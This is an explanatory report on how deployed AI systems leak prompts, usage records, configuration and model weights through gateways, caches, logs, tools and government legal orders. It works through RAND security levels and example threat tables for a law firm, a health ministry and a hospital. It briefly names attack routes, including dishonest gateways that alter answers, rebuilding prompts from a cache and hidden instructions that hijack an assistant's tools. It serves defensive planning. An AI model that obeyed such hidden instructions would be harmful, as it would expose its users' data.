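# How deployed AI systems leak information about their operation, at home and abroad, and how leaks are prevented

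## How a deployed AI system handles a request, and what it could give away

A deployed AI system consists of a trained model and the machines and software through which people use it. In chatbots and coding assistants, the model is usually a large language model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers called weights. Inference means running the trained model to produce an answer, and an inference server is a machine that does this. The model reads and writes tokens. *How does an LLM work?*, a page in the software company Modular's handbook, defines these as words, parts of words or single characters. A provider runs the model and sells access to individuals and to organisations that build it into their own products.

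The user sees only a text box and an answer, but the text passes through machines that often belong to several companies, and some of those companies keep copies. Suppose a law firm has built an assistant on a provider's model, and a lawyer there pastes in a draft merger agreement and asks which clauses the other side will resist.

### From the laptop to the gateway

The agreement starts as plain text on the lawyer's laptop, where a browser extension, a backup program or the firm's IT staff may be able to read it. The firm's application then adds a system prompt (the standing instructions that come before every conversation) and a list of the tools the model may use. It sends everything over an encrypted connection.

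Encryption can protect data in transit, at rest and in use. Encryption in transit scrambles data while it moves between two machines, so someone tapping the line gets unreadable bytes. Encryption at rest scrambles stored copies, so the data on a stolen disk cannot be read without the key. Encryption in use keeps data scrambled in memory while a processor works on it, so even the machine's operator cannot read it.

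Providers routinely encrypt data in transit and in storage. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* specifies TLS 1.2 or higher, the protocol that secures web traffic, for data in transit and the AES-256 cipher for stored data. The owner of the office network, the internet provider and any agency with access to the cable can see which machines are communicating, when, and how much they send, but they cannot read the agreement. The company that receives it can read it because it decrypts what arrives. *Ask in the Crowd* (2026) notes that cloud-hosted models need the user's prompt word for word.

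A request often arrives first at a gateway, which checks who is calling and decides where to send the request. LiteLLM's *Life of a Request* describes the steps in one widely used gateway program. The software checks the caller's key and budget, applies rate limits, picks a provider, translates the request into that provider's format and, after returning the answer, records the spending. A provider has its own gateway, but many customers put another company's gateway in front of it so they can reach many providers through a single account.

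The operator of an ordinary gateway can read everything that passes through it. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that the gateway ends the client's encrypted session and opens a new one to the provider. Between the two sessions, it holds prompts, answers, tool inputs and outputs, and any passwords or keys in plain text. Wang and Tian (2026) add in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* that the operator also writes the logs, so a customer who suspects the gateway can check only the gateway's own records. They cite a measurement of 428 commodity gateways in which researchers found operators inserting malicious code into answers and using decoy credentials that the researchers had planted. One operator moved money out of a researcher's wallet. This is good evidence that such abuse happens, but weak evidence about gateways that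 large cloud companies run.

Even when a customer connects directly to the provider, a third company may be involved at this point. For its American and European regional addresses, OpenAI uses a service from the network company Cloudflare to decrypt incoming traffic inside the chosen region.

### The inference server and its cache

The inference server works in two phases, described in the survey *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026). In the prefill phase, it processes all the tokens of the request at once. In the decoding phase, it produces the answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on everything before it. To avoid repeating calculations, the server stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in a key-value cache. For a long conversation, this cache can fill tens of gigabytes of expensive memory. Reserving a whole processor for one service leaves much of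 its capacity idle, so providers have a strong reason to let many customers share processors.

Those intermediate results are nearly as sensitive as the text, even though they look like meaningless numbers. Each entry corresponds to a particular token of the input, and *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) describes ways for someone who obtains the cache to rebuild the prompt from it. How long the cache exists therefore matters. OpenAI may keep it for up to 24 hours, encrypted, on the machines that hold the graphics processors. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes a cache that is held only in memory and deleted soon after a set lifetime ends. A later section covers what other customers can learn from a shared cache.

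While the server works on the agreement, anyone with administrator's control of the machine can ordinarily read it. That includes some of the provider's engineers and possibly those of the cloud company that owns the hardware. Researchers often model the provider as "honest but curious". *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) uses this term for a company that runs the service faithfully, because detected tampering would ruin its business, but that may analyse the data passing through. This is an assumption for designing defences, not evidence that any provider analyses the data. The paper's defence is to keep data encrypted while it is in use, on hardware with a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the processor that the machine's operator cannot look into.

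Xie and colleagues built a gateway whose operator cannot read the messages. They list what the operator can still see: the length and timing of each request and answer, the rhythm in which the answer arrives, the account, the provider and the number of tokens.

### Connected tools

If the assistant searches the web or queries the firm's document store, part of the conversation can leave the provider. OpenAI warns its customers that data sent to an outside tool server falls under that server's own retention policy, so a provider's promise to delete everything does not bind the tool's operator. Fetching a web page also reveals something, because the website's publisher may, as Anthropic notes, keep a record of the address requested. If the lawyer's assistant opens three pages about a small listed company on the same website in one evening, the website's owner has a hint about the deal.

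### The logs

A log is a stored record that software writes as it runs. By the time the lawyer reads the answer, several may exist.

Cloudflare's AI gateway logs requests by default. A log entry can hold the prompt, the answer, the time, the number of tokens, the cost and the type of program that sent the request, according to the company's *Logging*. A customer can tell the gateway not to save the prompt and the answer, but it will still save the rest.

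The provider also keeps its own logs. OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs may contain prompts and answers, and by default the company holds them for up to 30 days, or longer where the law requires it. Anthropic argues in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that some attacks, such as sending hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, show up only when its systems can compare many requests. It therefore requires 30 days of retention for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Claude Fable 5.2 among them, with a temporary exemption for some eligible customers.

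Anthropic says its staff cannot read these retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open those that automated systems flag, and each access goes into a log that the reviewers cannot alter. If users allow Anthropic to train on their consumer chats, the company removes the link to their identity before a small number of staff see the chats, according to its *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*. These are the companies' own descriptions, and customers have few ways to check them.

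Some customers can instead obtain zero data retention, under which the provider deletes requests and answers once it has processed them. Even then, Anthropic may keep a flagged session for up to two years. OpenAI keeps images that its filters flag as possible child sexual abuse material, which it must report by law, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The arrangement covers only content, so OpenAI also still keeps its audit logs, which record changes to users, keys and settings.

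The law firm may hold the fullest record. Business customers of ChatGPT can use OpenAI's Compliance Platform to pull logs from their workspace into the tools they use for audits and for gathering evidence in lawsuits. Anthropic gives business customers similar access to records, including transcripts of sessions on employees' own machines. These transcripts are kept for six years by default.

Running the model on the firm's own computers removes the provider from the path, but a request can still leak at many of the other points. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, tested popular programs for running models locally. They recovered prompts from memory after the model had finished, and found that some applications also wrote prompts to disk unencrypted. On 4 July 2026 they counted 32,723 publicly reachable servers running one such program, Ollama.

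### Four kinds of operational information

What these stops hold falls into four kinds.

*Content* is the prompts, the answers and any files that go with them. If the lawyer's question mentions the highest price the client will pay, a seller who reads it can hold out for that price.

*Usage records* show who used the system, when, how much and on what topic. They can do harm even if no content leaks. If a rival bidder learns that the firm's merger team has tripled its use of the assistant, working late at night on questions about one industry, the bidder may work out that a deal is coming and who the target is. Providers tend to guard these records less closely than content. For example, OpenAI's promise to store a customer's data in a chosen region doesn't cover account details, usage statistics or billing.

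*Configuration* covers system prompts, tool lists, internal addresses and other settings, including the credentials that connect the system to its tools. An intruder can use it to learn how the system is set up, and sometimes to get into the connected tools. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes how attackers stole access tokens (digital passes, unrelated to units of text) from a sales chatbot called Drift in August 2025. The attackers used them to enter the customer databases of companies that used the chatbot, and took large volumes of data.

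*The model* means the weights, the code that runs them and the methods behind them. Anyone with the weights can run a copy without paying and without the provider's safeguards. Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network, where no one could recall them. Methods can also be worth stealing. Hurel and colleagues cite the American prosecution of a former Google employee for allegedly stealing designs for the company's AI supercomputing centres.

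Hurel and colleagues wrote for the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, about outside experts who test AI models. Their list is more detailed, with seven types of access, but it leaves out usage records. That may suit testers, who seldom see other people's traffic, but it would be a serious gap for a law firm.

### Who might receive it, and how

The same record can reach very different parties, and each has its own usual routes.

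| Party | Lawful routes | Unlawful or accidental routes |
|---|---|---|
| Other customers | Ordinary use of the same model | A fault that mixes up accounts; signals from shared machines |
| Staff and suppliers | Review of flagged conversations; running a gateway, cloud or tool under contract | Browsing without cause; selling records or code |
| Criminals | Information that someone has left public | Stolen passwords; dishonest gateways; hidden instructions in documents |
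| Home government | Warrants, subpoenas and other legal orders | Surveillance that its own law forbids |
| Foreign governments | Orders to companies within their reach; requests through treaties | Hacking; recruiting an employee |
| Foreign companies | Buying access; reading published research | Stolen weights or code; accounts under false names |

The parties also differ greatly in skill and money, and the next section uses these differences to define a scale of security levels. The table's columns are not as clearly separated as they look. In 2025 OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have trained its own models on the answers of OpenAI's models, a practice known as distillation. Hurel and colleagues point out that OpenAI was alleging abuse of a service open to paying customers, not illegal access. Whether a disclosure is lawful also depends on which country's law applies, because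 one country may order a company to make a disclosure that another forbids.

### Three questions to ask of every record

How each copy along the path should be protected depends on where the data is stored, who can read it, and who can be ordered to produce it. The providers' own terms show that these answers can easily differ. Data stored in Tokyo, for example, may not be under Japanese control.

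OpenAI customers can choose to have their content stored in Japan, but OpenAI does not offer regional processing there, so it may process the content, and temporarily store it, in another country. OpenAI offers both regional storage and regional processing in Europe and the United States.

A company can store data without being able to read it. OpenAI has announced an option in which it stores the content but the customer controls the encryption keys, so OpenAI's staff cannot read it. Under another arrangement, OpenAI keeps content in encrypted logs and excludes it from human review "unless required by applicable law". That exception suggests that the company could open the logs if it had to. A policy against reading content protects it less than making it unreadable to staff, and the difference matters most when a court orders the company to disclose the content.

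The order would go to whoever holds the record, which can depend on how the customer buys the model. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, Amazon is the data processor for Claude and keeps any retained conversations. On Claude Platform on AWS, which also carries Amazon's name, Anthropic is the processor. AWS's *Data retention* describes a Bedrock setting that stops Amazon from writing requests and answers to lasting storage or sharing them with the model's maker, so neither company would have much content to hand over. A court could still order the law firm to produce its own copy.

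## Listing what could leak, to whom, and how capable they are

No organisation can guard every copy of every record equally well, so security staff begin with a threat model. It lists what could leak, who might want it, how they could get it and how much harm would follow.

A table is a simple way to build this list. Each row pairs a kind of information with a route by which it could leak, such as conversations read using a stolen password, and each column is a party that might want the information. Every cell gets a score for harm, from 1 (a nuisance) to 5 (lasting damage to many people), and a score for ease, from 1 (the party would need enormous effort or would probably not try) to 5 (it needs almost no effort). Multiplying the two scores gives a rough order in which to address the leaks. This method is crude, since an unlikely disaster can score the same as a constant annoyance, but filling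 in every cell makes people consider combinations they would otherwise skip.

An organisation can judge for itself how much harm a leak would do. How easily the leak could happen is harder to judge, because that depends on what attackers can do, and few customers know much about spies. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND tried to assess this for one asset, a model's weights.

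### How RAND built its five levels

RAND's team interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff at leading AI companies. With their advice, the team first sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It then used the interviews and published cases to list 38 attack vectors, or techniques that bring a thief closer to the weights, in nine categories. They range from cracking passwords and bribing employees to an armed break-in. The team included most of them because it found a real case of their use. It also included some that several experts vouched for, or that most experts thought likely to appear soon.

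Experts then rated, from 1 to 5, how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each technique against an ordinary technology company with basic defences. Each security measure went into the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the technique it blocks. Eight techniques are probably feasible only for the two strongest classes, which are mostly state agencies, so the upper levels include measures that many companies may never have considered.

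The table below matches each level to its attackers. The budgets are RAND's, reprinted in a follow-up study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

| Level | Attackers it should stop | One operation, at most | Some controls it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor login; access logs |
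| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights kept on servers and off laptops; hardware security keys; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; approval by more than one person; a programme to detect disloyal insiders |
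| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, one year, $10 million | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware; encryption of the weights while in use |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Weights on a fully isolated network, except in production use |

Each level includes everything below it. SL2 leaves out insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. At SL3, the provider must assume that an attacker already has some access. At SL4, the provider no longer relies on software alone for its most important defences. The number of independent security layers rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible.

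RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the upper levels. Some thought SL3's measures would be enough against everyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND also mostly assumed that a state attacker would be foreign and working in secret. It warns that a company's weights will be much harder to protect if its own country's intelligence services conduct operations at home.

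The levels also cover only weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend them to the know-how behind a model and list 44 attack vectors. Their experts judged several, including exposed credentials, faulty settings and tricking staff, feasible even for amateurs. Neither study sets levels for customers' conversations or usage records. A developer may reasonably protect different assets to different levels, so customers can infer little about the safety of their chats from a high level for the weights.

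### Where leading developers stand in 2026

Outside estimates put the leading developers at about SL3. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a task force on reaching SL5 and deals with these companies, told a conference in May 2025 that most were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, a few had perhaps begun on SL4, and some were much further behind (Thiergart 2025, *Security*). She called this her own estimation and said the levels were "not publicly stated anywhere". A 2026 essay, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts the companies broadly at SL3, with a few controls closer to SL4. One of these is Anthropic's cap on outgoing data, which the company enforces in the network, whereas SL4 calls for enforcement in hardware.

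Anthropic's statements suggest that its security is slightly short of SL3. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post summarising the company's 186-page document, Anthropic designs its protections to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It excludes sophisticated insiders and governments that use chains of previously unknown software flaws, and adds that no leading developer can yet stop such attackers. RAND's SL3, by contrast, is meant to cover insiders as senior as a leading researcher. Anthropic (2026) records in its policy's version history that it widened its exclusion of insiders in May 2025. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

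Anthropic's plans are more ambitious. In the October 2026 update of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, it reports building prototype environments to test how much productivity it would lose by working on isolated networks. It aims to complete most of a list of security improvements by July 2027. It also says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

A security level for weights may be a poor guide to how well other routes are protected. The same blog post describes how contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in April 2026 and obtained a key to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, which the company had released only to selected users. The model was reachable for about two weeks, although Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors did not reach any weights or customer data.

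All this is weak evidence, because the companies describe their own defences and hold back details that would help attackers. Anthropic's report, for example, lists ten controls, but the public version blacks out caveats on six of them without showing which six. Outsiders base their estimates on such descriptions and on private conversations. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a review of nine companies, found that even the fuller safety frameworks sometimes lack measurable thresholds and truly independent audits. SL3 is a reasonable guess for how well the best-protected companies secure their weights, but no one outside them can confirm it.

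### What laws and company policies demand

The main laws don't set a numbered security level. The EU's AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most capable general-purpose models. The Act's voluntary code of practice asks companies to specify which attackers they intend to withstand, including insiders and outsiders who do not work for a state, which are roughly the attackers SL3 covers. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, but lets them decide how strong that security should be. For personal data, such as patient records, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires security "appropriate to the risk".

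Company policies are more specific, but less binding than they seem. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counts 11 policies that deal with securing weights. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons, or that could dramatically speed up AI research. It presents this as advice for the whole industry and says the company cannot commit to following it alone.

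In an earlier version, Anthropic promised protection against states at a later stage. The blog post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* called that promise not really credible without a more detailed plan, and noted that Google DeepMind's planning stopped at SL4. Anthropic's current wording is more candid, but it gives customers less to hold the company to.

### A health ministry's table

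Suppose a European health ministry uses an American provider's model in an assistant for its civil servants. They use it to draft pandemic plans and prepare for price talks with drug companies, and they paste in hospital reports that contain patient details. The assistant can search the ministry's databases, and the provider keeps conversations for 30 days. The ministry and its scores are invented, and a real ministry would base its scores on its own staff's judgements.

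The table lists staff, suppliers and other customers as routes because this ministry cares most about who ends up with the records. Each cell shows harm × ease. Ease includes willingness, as in RAND's scores.

| Information | Route | US government | Hostile state | Criminal group | Drug company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Legal order to the provider | 4 × 4 = 16 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 4 × 1 = 4 | 4 × 2 = 8 |
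| Conversations | Stolen staff password | 4 × 2 = 8 | 5 × 4 = 20 | 4 × 4 = 16 | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| Conversations | Hidden instructions that hijack a tool | 4 × 1 = 4 | 5 × 3 = 15 | 4 × 3 = 12 | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| Conversations | Bribed employee at the provider or a supplier | 4 × 1 = 4 | 5 × 3 = 15 | 4 × 2 = 8 | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| Conversations | Signals from shared servers | 4 × 1 = 4 | 5 × 2 = 10 | 4 × 2 = 8 | 4 × 1 = 4 |
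| Usage records | Legal order to the provider | 3 × 4 = 12 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Usage records | Watching encrypted traffic | 3 × 3 = 9 | 3 × 4 = 12 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| Settings and keys | Credentials left exposed | 4 × 2 = 8 | 5 × 5 = 25 | 5 × 5 = 25 | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| The model | Theft of the weights | 1 × 1 = 1 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 1 × 1 = 1 |

Exposed keys score highest because they are easy to exploit and could open the databases behind the assistant. A criminal group could lock those databases and demand a ransom. RAND cites reports that the WannaCry ransomware hit 40 percent of health care organisations. Drug companies score low on most routes because few would risk a crime, though one could seek documents through a lawsuit. Theft of the weights would severely harm the provider, but the weights contain none of the ministry's conversations unless someone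 has trained the model on them.

The five worst cells depend on the opponent:

| Rank | If the opponent is a state | If the opponent is a criminal group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exposed keys (25) | Exposed keys (25) |
| 2 | Stolen password (20) | Stolen password (16) |
| 3 | US order for conversations (16) | Hijacked tool (12) |
| Joint 4 | Hijacked tool; bribed employee (15 each) | Bribed employee; signals from shared servers (8 each) |

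The top two are the same whichever opponent the ministry fears, so it should fix them first. If the opponent is a criminal group, the American legal order is no longer a threat, which removes much of the reason to pay extra for a European provider.

Small changes can reorder the rest of the ranking. If the provider agreed to delete conversations immediately, the ease of obtaining them through a US order might fall from 4 to 2, and the score for that route to 8. Usage records would then move into the top five, because the provider would still have some to hand over and a hostile state could still watch the traffic. Each score also describes a single attempt, but many criminal groups may try the same attack, so their column probably understates the danger.

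### The case against numbered levels

Numbered security levels encourage box-ticking. A provider could buy the right products, write the right policies and announce SL3 while a forgotten copy of the weights sits on a poorly protected server. RAND acknowledges that a prescriptive list can distract an organisation from its particular needs, and says its benchmarks are not a compliance regime. The level may also mean little against a determined state. Intruders have breached American intelligence agencies, and in 2024 RAND did not believe that off-the-shelf products could protect an internet-connected system from a capable state.

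Defenders of the levels reply that the levels help an organisation decide what to do next. Each level costs much more than the one before, so RAND generally advises doing one level well before paying for another. The ministry's two worst cells mostly need measures from SL1 and SL2, such as hardware security keys and checks for faulty settings, so isolated networks can wait.

Defences that a state could eventually defeat may still protect a target by increasing the effort an attack requires. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can run more than 100 standard operations a year but only a handful of top-priority ones. If only a top-priority operation can breach a provider, the state has to weigh that provider against everything else it wants to steal.

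This argument is weaker than the budgets suggest, because an agency that has already built its tools can reuse them cheaply. AI is also reducing the time and resources that attackers need, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026). *Closing the AI Security Gap* says that the time between discovering a flaw and confirming a way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. The controls that RAND matched to each class of attacker in 2024 may now stop only attackers weaker than that class.

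RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design that offers stronger protection using proven technology, but allows only limited connectivity and fixed software. According to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, Thiergart's group aims to let American developers switch on SL5 within three to six months of deciding to.

The levels are therefore useful for planning, but a provider's claim to have reached one is a poor reason to trust it with patient records. The levels don't help with the ministry's third-worst cell, because a US agency with a valid order doesn't need to break in.

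## Working out which governments can demand the records

Governments address legal orders to people and companies. If a government can fine a company or jail its managers, it can usually make the company retrieve data stored in any country. The server's location still matters, because local police can seize the machine. Putting the server in another country therefore tends to let that country's government obtain the records too, and seldom stops any other government from obtaining them.

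A customer has to trace companies as well as machines. The health ministry in the last section would list the provider, its parent, the cloud company that owns the hardware and the operator of any gateway in between. It would then check where each has staff, property or customers.

### How an American order reaches a server abroad

In 2013 Microsoft refused to give American investigators a customer's emails because it stored them in Dublin. An appeals court in New York sided with the company in 2016. Congress ended the dispute with the *CLOUD Act* (2018) before the Supreme Court ruled.

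The core of the act is one sentence of the US Code, *Title 18, § 2713*. It requires a provider to preserve or disclose communications and customer records within its "possession, custody, or control", whether they are inside or outside the United States. The sentence defines how far existing warrants, court orders and subpoenas reach, without creating a new kind of order.

Most disputes will be about whether a company controls the data, which American courts generally take to mean that it has the legal right or the practical ability to obtain it. A parent company in California whose engineers can export a database from its German subsidiary will struggle to deny control. A parent with no login, no key and no contractual right to the data has a better argument, though few published rulings address it for cloud services. The same rules apply to foreign companies that do enough business in the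 United States to fall under its courts' jurisdiction.

The act applies to providers of two kinds of service. An "electronic communication service" lets users send and receive messages. A "remote computing service" is defined in § 2711(2) as computer storage or processing offered to the public over an electronic communications system. A hosted AI model fits the second definition well because it takes in text, processes it and often stores it. Investigators already send warrants to companies that host such models. In October 2025, Forbes reported on one that ordered OpenAI to hand over information about a ChatGPT user.

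*Required disclosure of customer communications or records* (§ 2703) covers content held by a remote computing service only if the provider may not access it for any purpose beyond storage and processing. A provider that trains on its users' chats arguably has such a purpose. Prosecutors could still use ordinary subpoenas and search warrants to get the chats, and American courts were applying the control test to documents abroad decades before 2018. The definition therefore probably matters more for the user's safeguards than for whether the government gets the data.

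Those safeguards vary with the kind of record. For content, investigators normally get a warrant, which requires a judge to find probable cause. For most usage records, they need a court order based on "specific and articulable facts". A subpoena, which often involves no judge, is enough for the customer's name, session times and durations, network addresses and means of payment. An agency that uses a subpoena for these records doesn't have to tell the customer. The rival bidder's clue in the first section, a sudden rise in late-night use, is therefore among the easiest things for an American agency to obtain.

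### The narrow way out

Under § 2703(h), a provider has 14 days to ask a judge to cancel or narrow an order for content because the order conflicts with foreign law. The provider must reasonably believe that the customer is not an American and does not live in the United States, and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government". The judge can grant the request only after finding that the customer fits that description, that disclosure would break the foreign law, and that the interests of justice favour the provider. The judge weighs, among other things, both countries' interests, the penalties the provider faces and whether investigators could get the evidence in a less damaging way. While the judge decides, the provider must preserve the data but usually need not hand it over.

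To qualify, a government needs an executive agreement with the United States and must give providers similar rights under its own law, according to WilmerHale's *Congress Enacts Law Clarifying Reach of Warrants for Overseas Data*. At the end of 2025, only the United Kingdom and Australia had agreements in force. The EU and the United States had opened talks in 2019 but had not reached an agreement.

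An agreement under the CLOUD Act also lets the partner government seek data directly from American providers. The Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* (2018) explains that these requests must concern serious crime and must not target Americans. An agreement with Britain therefore gives British police a faster way to reach data that American companies hold, as well as giving British customers a possible defence against American orders.

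If no agreement exists, a provider can still ask a judge to weigh the conflict under older, judge-made rules, which Congress left in place. Judges who apply these rules often order disclosure anyway.

### Surveillance under a law that has lapsed

American intelligence agencies have a separate route, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), for targeting foreigners believed to be abroad and compelling American communications and cloud companies to help. A special court approves the whole programme for up to a year at a time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), so no judge reviews targets individually. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, a figure cited in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

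Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026, but collection continues. Orders already in effect remain valid until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026), and the court can still hold an uncooperative provider in contempt. The court reportedly approved the latest programme in March 2026, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026).

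Members of both parties want to restore the law before the new Congress sits, possibly by attaching it to the annual defence bill, but as of 18 November they had not decided whether to do so. Opponents want agencies to get a warrant before they search the collected data for Americans' communications. Foreign customers would gain nothing, because the warrant would protect only Americans.

A 2024 law also widened the range of companies that the government can compel. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice, told Congress that the law now covers "a dizzying range" of American companies and organisations. The change matters less to hosted AI providers than to landlords and equipment suppliers, because the older definition already included remote computing services.

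If Congress does nothing, then from March 2027 agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target. To get one, they will have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. That requirement would protect a surgeon or an ordinary business fairly well, but it would do much less for the health ministry, because FISA counts a foreign government, or any part of one, as a foreign power.

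### What European law blocks and what it demands

European law limits the effect of such orders. Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a foreign court's demand for personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance, though a company may have another lawful ground for transferring the data. The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, adds similar rules for non-personal data, such as a drug-price model that contains no names.

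Article 32 of the Data Act requires cloud providers to take adequate technical, organisational and legal measures against foreign government access that would conflict with EU or national law. If no treaty covers the demand, the provider may comply only when three conditions hold:

- the foreign system requires the order to give reasons, be proportionate and be specific, for example by naming a suspect;
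- a foreign court can review the provider's objection;
- that court can take account of the legal interests that European law protects.

Even then, the provider may hand over only the minimum. It must tell the customer first, unless an investigation requires secrecy.

An American warrant could plausibly meet these conditions, since it is specific and a judge has reviewed it. A secret directive under Section 702 would be much less likely to meet them. On paper, Article 32 therefore protects more strongly against intelligence collection than against criminal investigations, but a provider that receives a secret directive may be unable to tell anyone in Europe about it.

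Article 28 is more immediately useful to a buyer. Each provider must publish which country's jurisdiction its infrastructure falls under and what measures it takes against conflicting foreign access, so a customer can compare providers before signing. But providers write these descriptions themselves, and a customer learns very little from a sentence such as "we challenge unlawful requests" about what happens when a request is lawful in the country that made it.

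The EU also lets its own authorities demand data from providers regardless of where it is stored. Since 18 August 2026, under the e-Evidence Regulation, a judge in one member state can send a production order directly to a provider's representative in another. The provider normally has ten days to answer, or eight hours in an emergency. If the order is for content, the offence must generally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years, with exceptions for certain crimes. Providers that ignore an order can be fined up to 2 percent of their worldwide turnover.

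The regulation covers services for which storing users' data is a defining component. An assistant that keeps a searchable history of chats probably qualifies, but it is less clear whether API access to a model does if the provider deletes everything. An American customer of a French provider should therefore check which records the French government can demand, as French customers of American providers do with the US government.

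### China's laws and the DeepSeek findings

China's laws are broader and leave a company less room to object. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law requires all organisations and citizens to support intelligence work and keep it secret. The Data Security Law requires them to cooperate when police or state security agencies collect data, though those agencies must follow approval procedures. It also forbids organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official permission. A foreign customer's own government may therefore be unable to get records that Chinese agencies can obtain.

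Lawyers disagree about how far Article 7 applies outside China, and the Chinese government denies that it makes companies break other countries' laws. Few cases become public because of the duty of secrecy, so the absence of known orders is weak evidence of safety.

In April 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator published its finding that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' personal data to companies in China and the United States without the users' consent. DeepSeek had sent the text of users' prompts, along with device and network information, to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, an affiliate of TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek said it used the company's services to improve security and the user experience. It stopped sending prompts on 10 April, and the regulator told it to have the transferred prompts destroyed.

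The regulator's findings show that prompts reached a second company subject to Chinese law, and that users had no way of knowing this. The regulator did not find that the Chinese government had received anything. The findings concern DeepSeek's own app and website. A customer who downloads DeepSeek's weights and runs them on a server in Seoul sends no prompts to China, unless the surrounding software sends them there.

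### A Frankfurt hospital's prompts

Suppose a hospital in Frankfurt uses an American provider's AI assistant. The provider's German subsidiary stores the prompts in Frankfurt for 30 days. Prosecutors in Boston suspect that an American device maker has bribed one of the surgeons, and they want the surgeon's conversations with the assistant.

The prosecutors begin with a preservation request, which doesn't require a judge's approval. The provider must then keep the surgeon's existing records for 90 days, and for another 90 if the prosecutors ask again, even though it would normally delete those conversations after 30 days.

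The prosecutors use a subpoena to get the account's basic details and session times. To get the conversations, they persuade a federal judge that there is probable cause and obtain a warrant. Justice Department guidance from 2017 encourages prosecutors to approach an organisation directly, where practical, before going to its cloud provider. In this case they fear that the hospital would warn the surgeon, so they serve the warrant on the American parent company and ask the judge to forbid the company from telling the hospital.

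The parent's engineers can retrieve the Frankfurt records, so the company has control under § 2713. Its lawyers can't use § 2703(h) unless an executive agreement covers Germany. They argue instead, under the older rules, that disclosure would breach the GDPR and German medical confidentiality, and that the prosecutors should use the legal-assistance treaty. The judge might agree, or might decide that the treaty route would be too slow and uphold the warrant.

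If the provider holds the encryption keys, its staff export the conversations, decrypt them and send them to Boston. The provider could face mounting fines for contempt if it refuses, or a German investigation and a GDPR fine of up to 4 percent of worldwide turnover if it complies. The hospital may learn of the disclosure months later, when the secrecy order ends, and the patients named in the prompts may never find out.

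If only the hospital holds the keys, the provider hands over the usage records and a file no one can read without those keys. The CLOUD Act does not itself require a provider to decrypt data it has no means of decrypting. To read the conversations, the prosecutors must go to the hospital, most likely by asking German authorities for help under the treaty. A German court then applies German law, and the hospital can argue its case. The conversations may still end up in Boston, but only with the hospital's knowledge and a German judge's approval.

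This protection depends on technical details that sales pages often leave unclear. Many services let customers "manage" a key that sits inside the provider's own key system. If the provider's software can use the key without the customer's agreement, the provider may be able to decrypt the file. The model also has to work on readable text, so an order to capture future prompts could succeed even if an order for stored ones fails, unless a trusted execution environment keeps the provider from reading them. Copies may also exist outside the encrypted store, such as conversations that abuse filters have flagged. A hospital with zero data retention would have left much less for the first preservation request to freeze.

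### Choosing where to run the model

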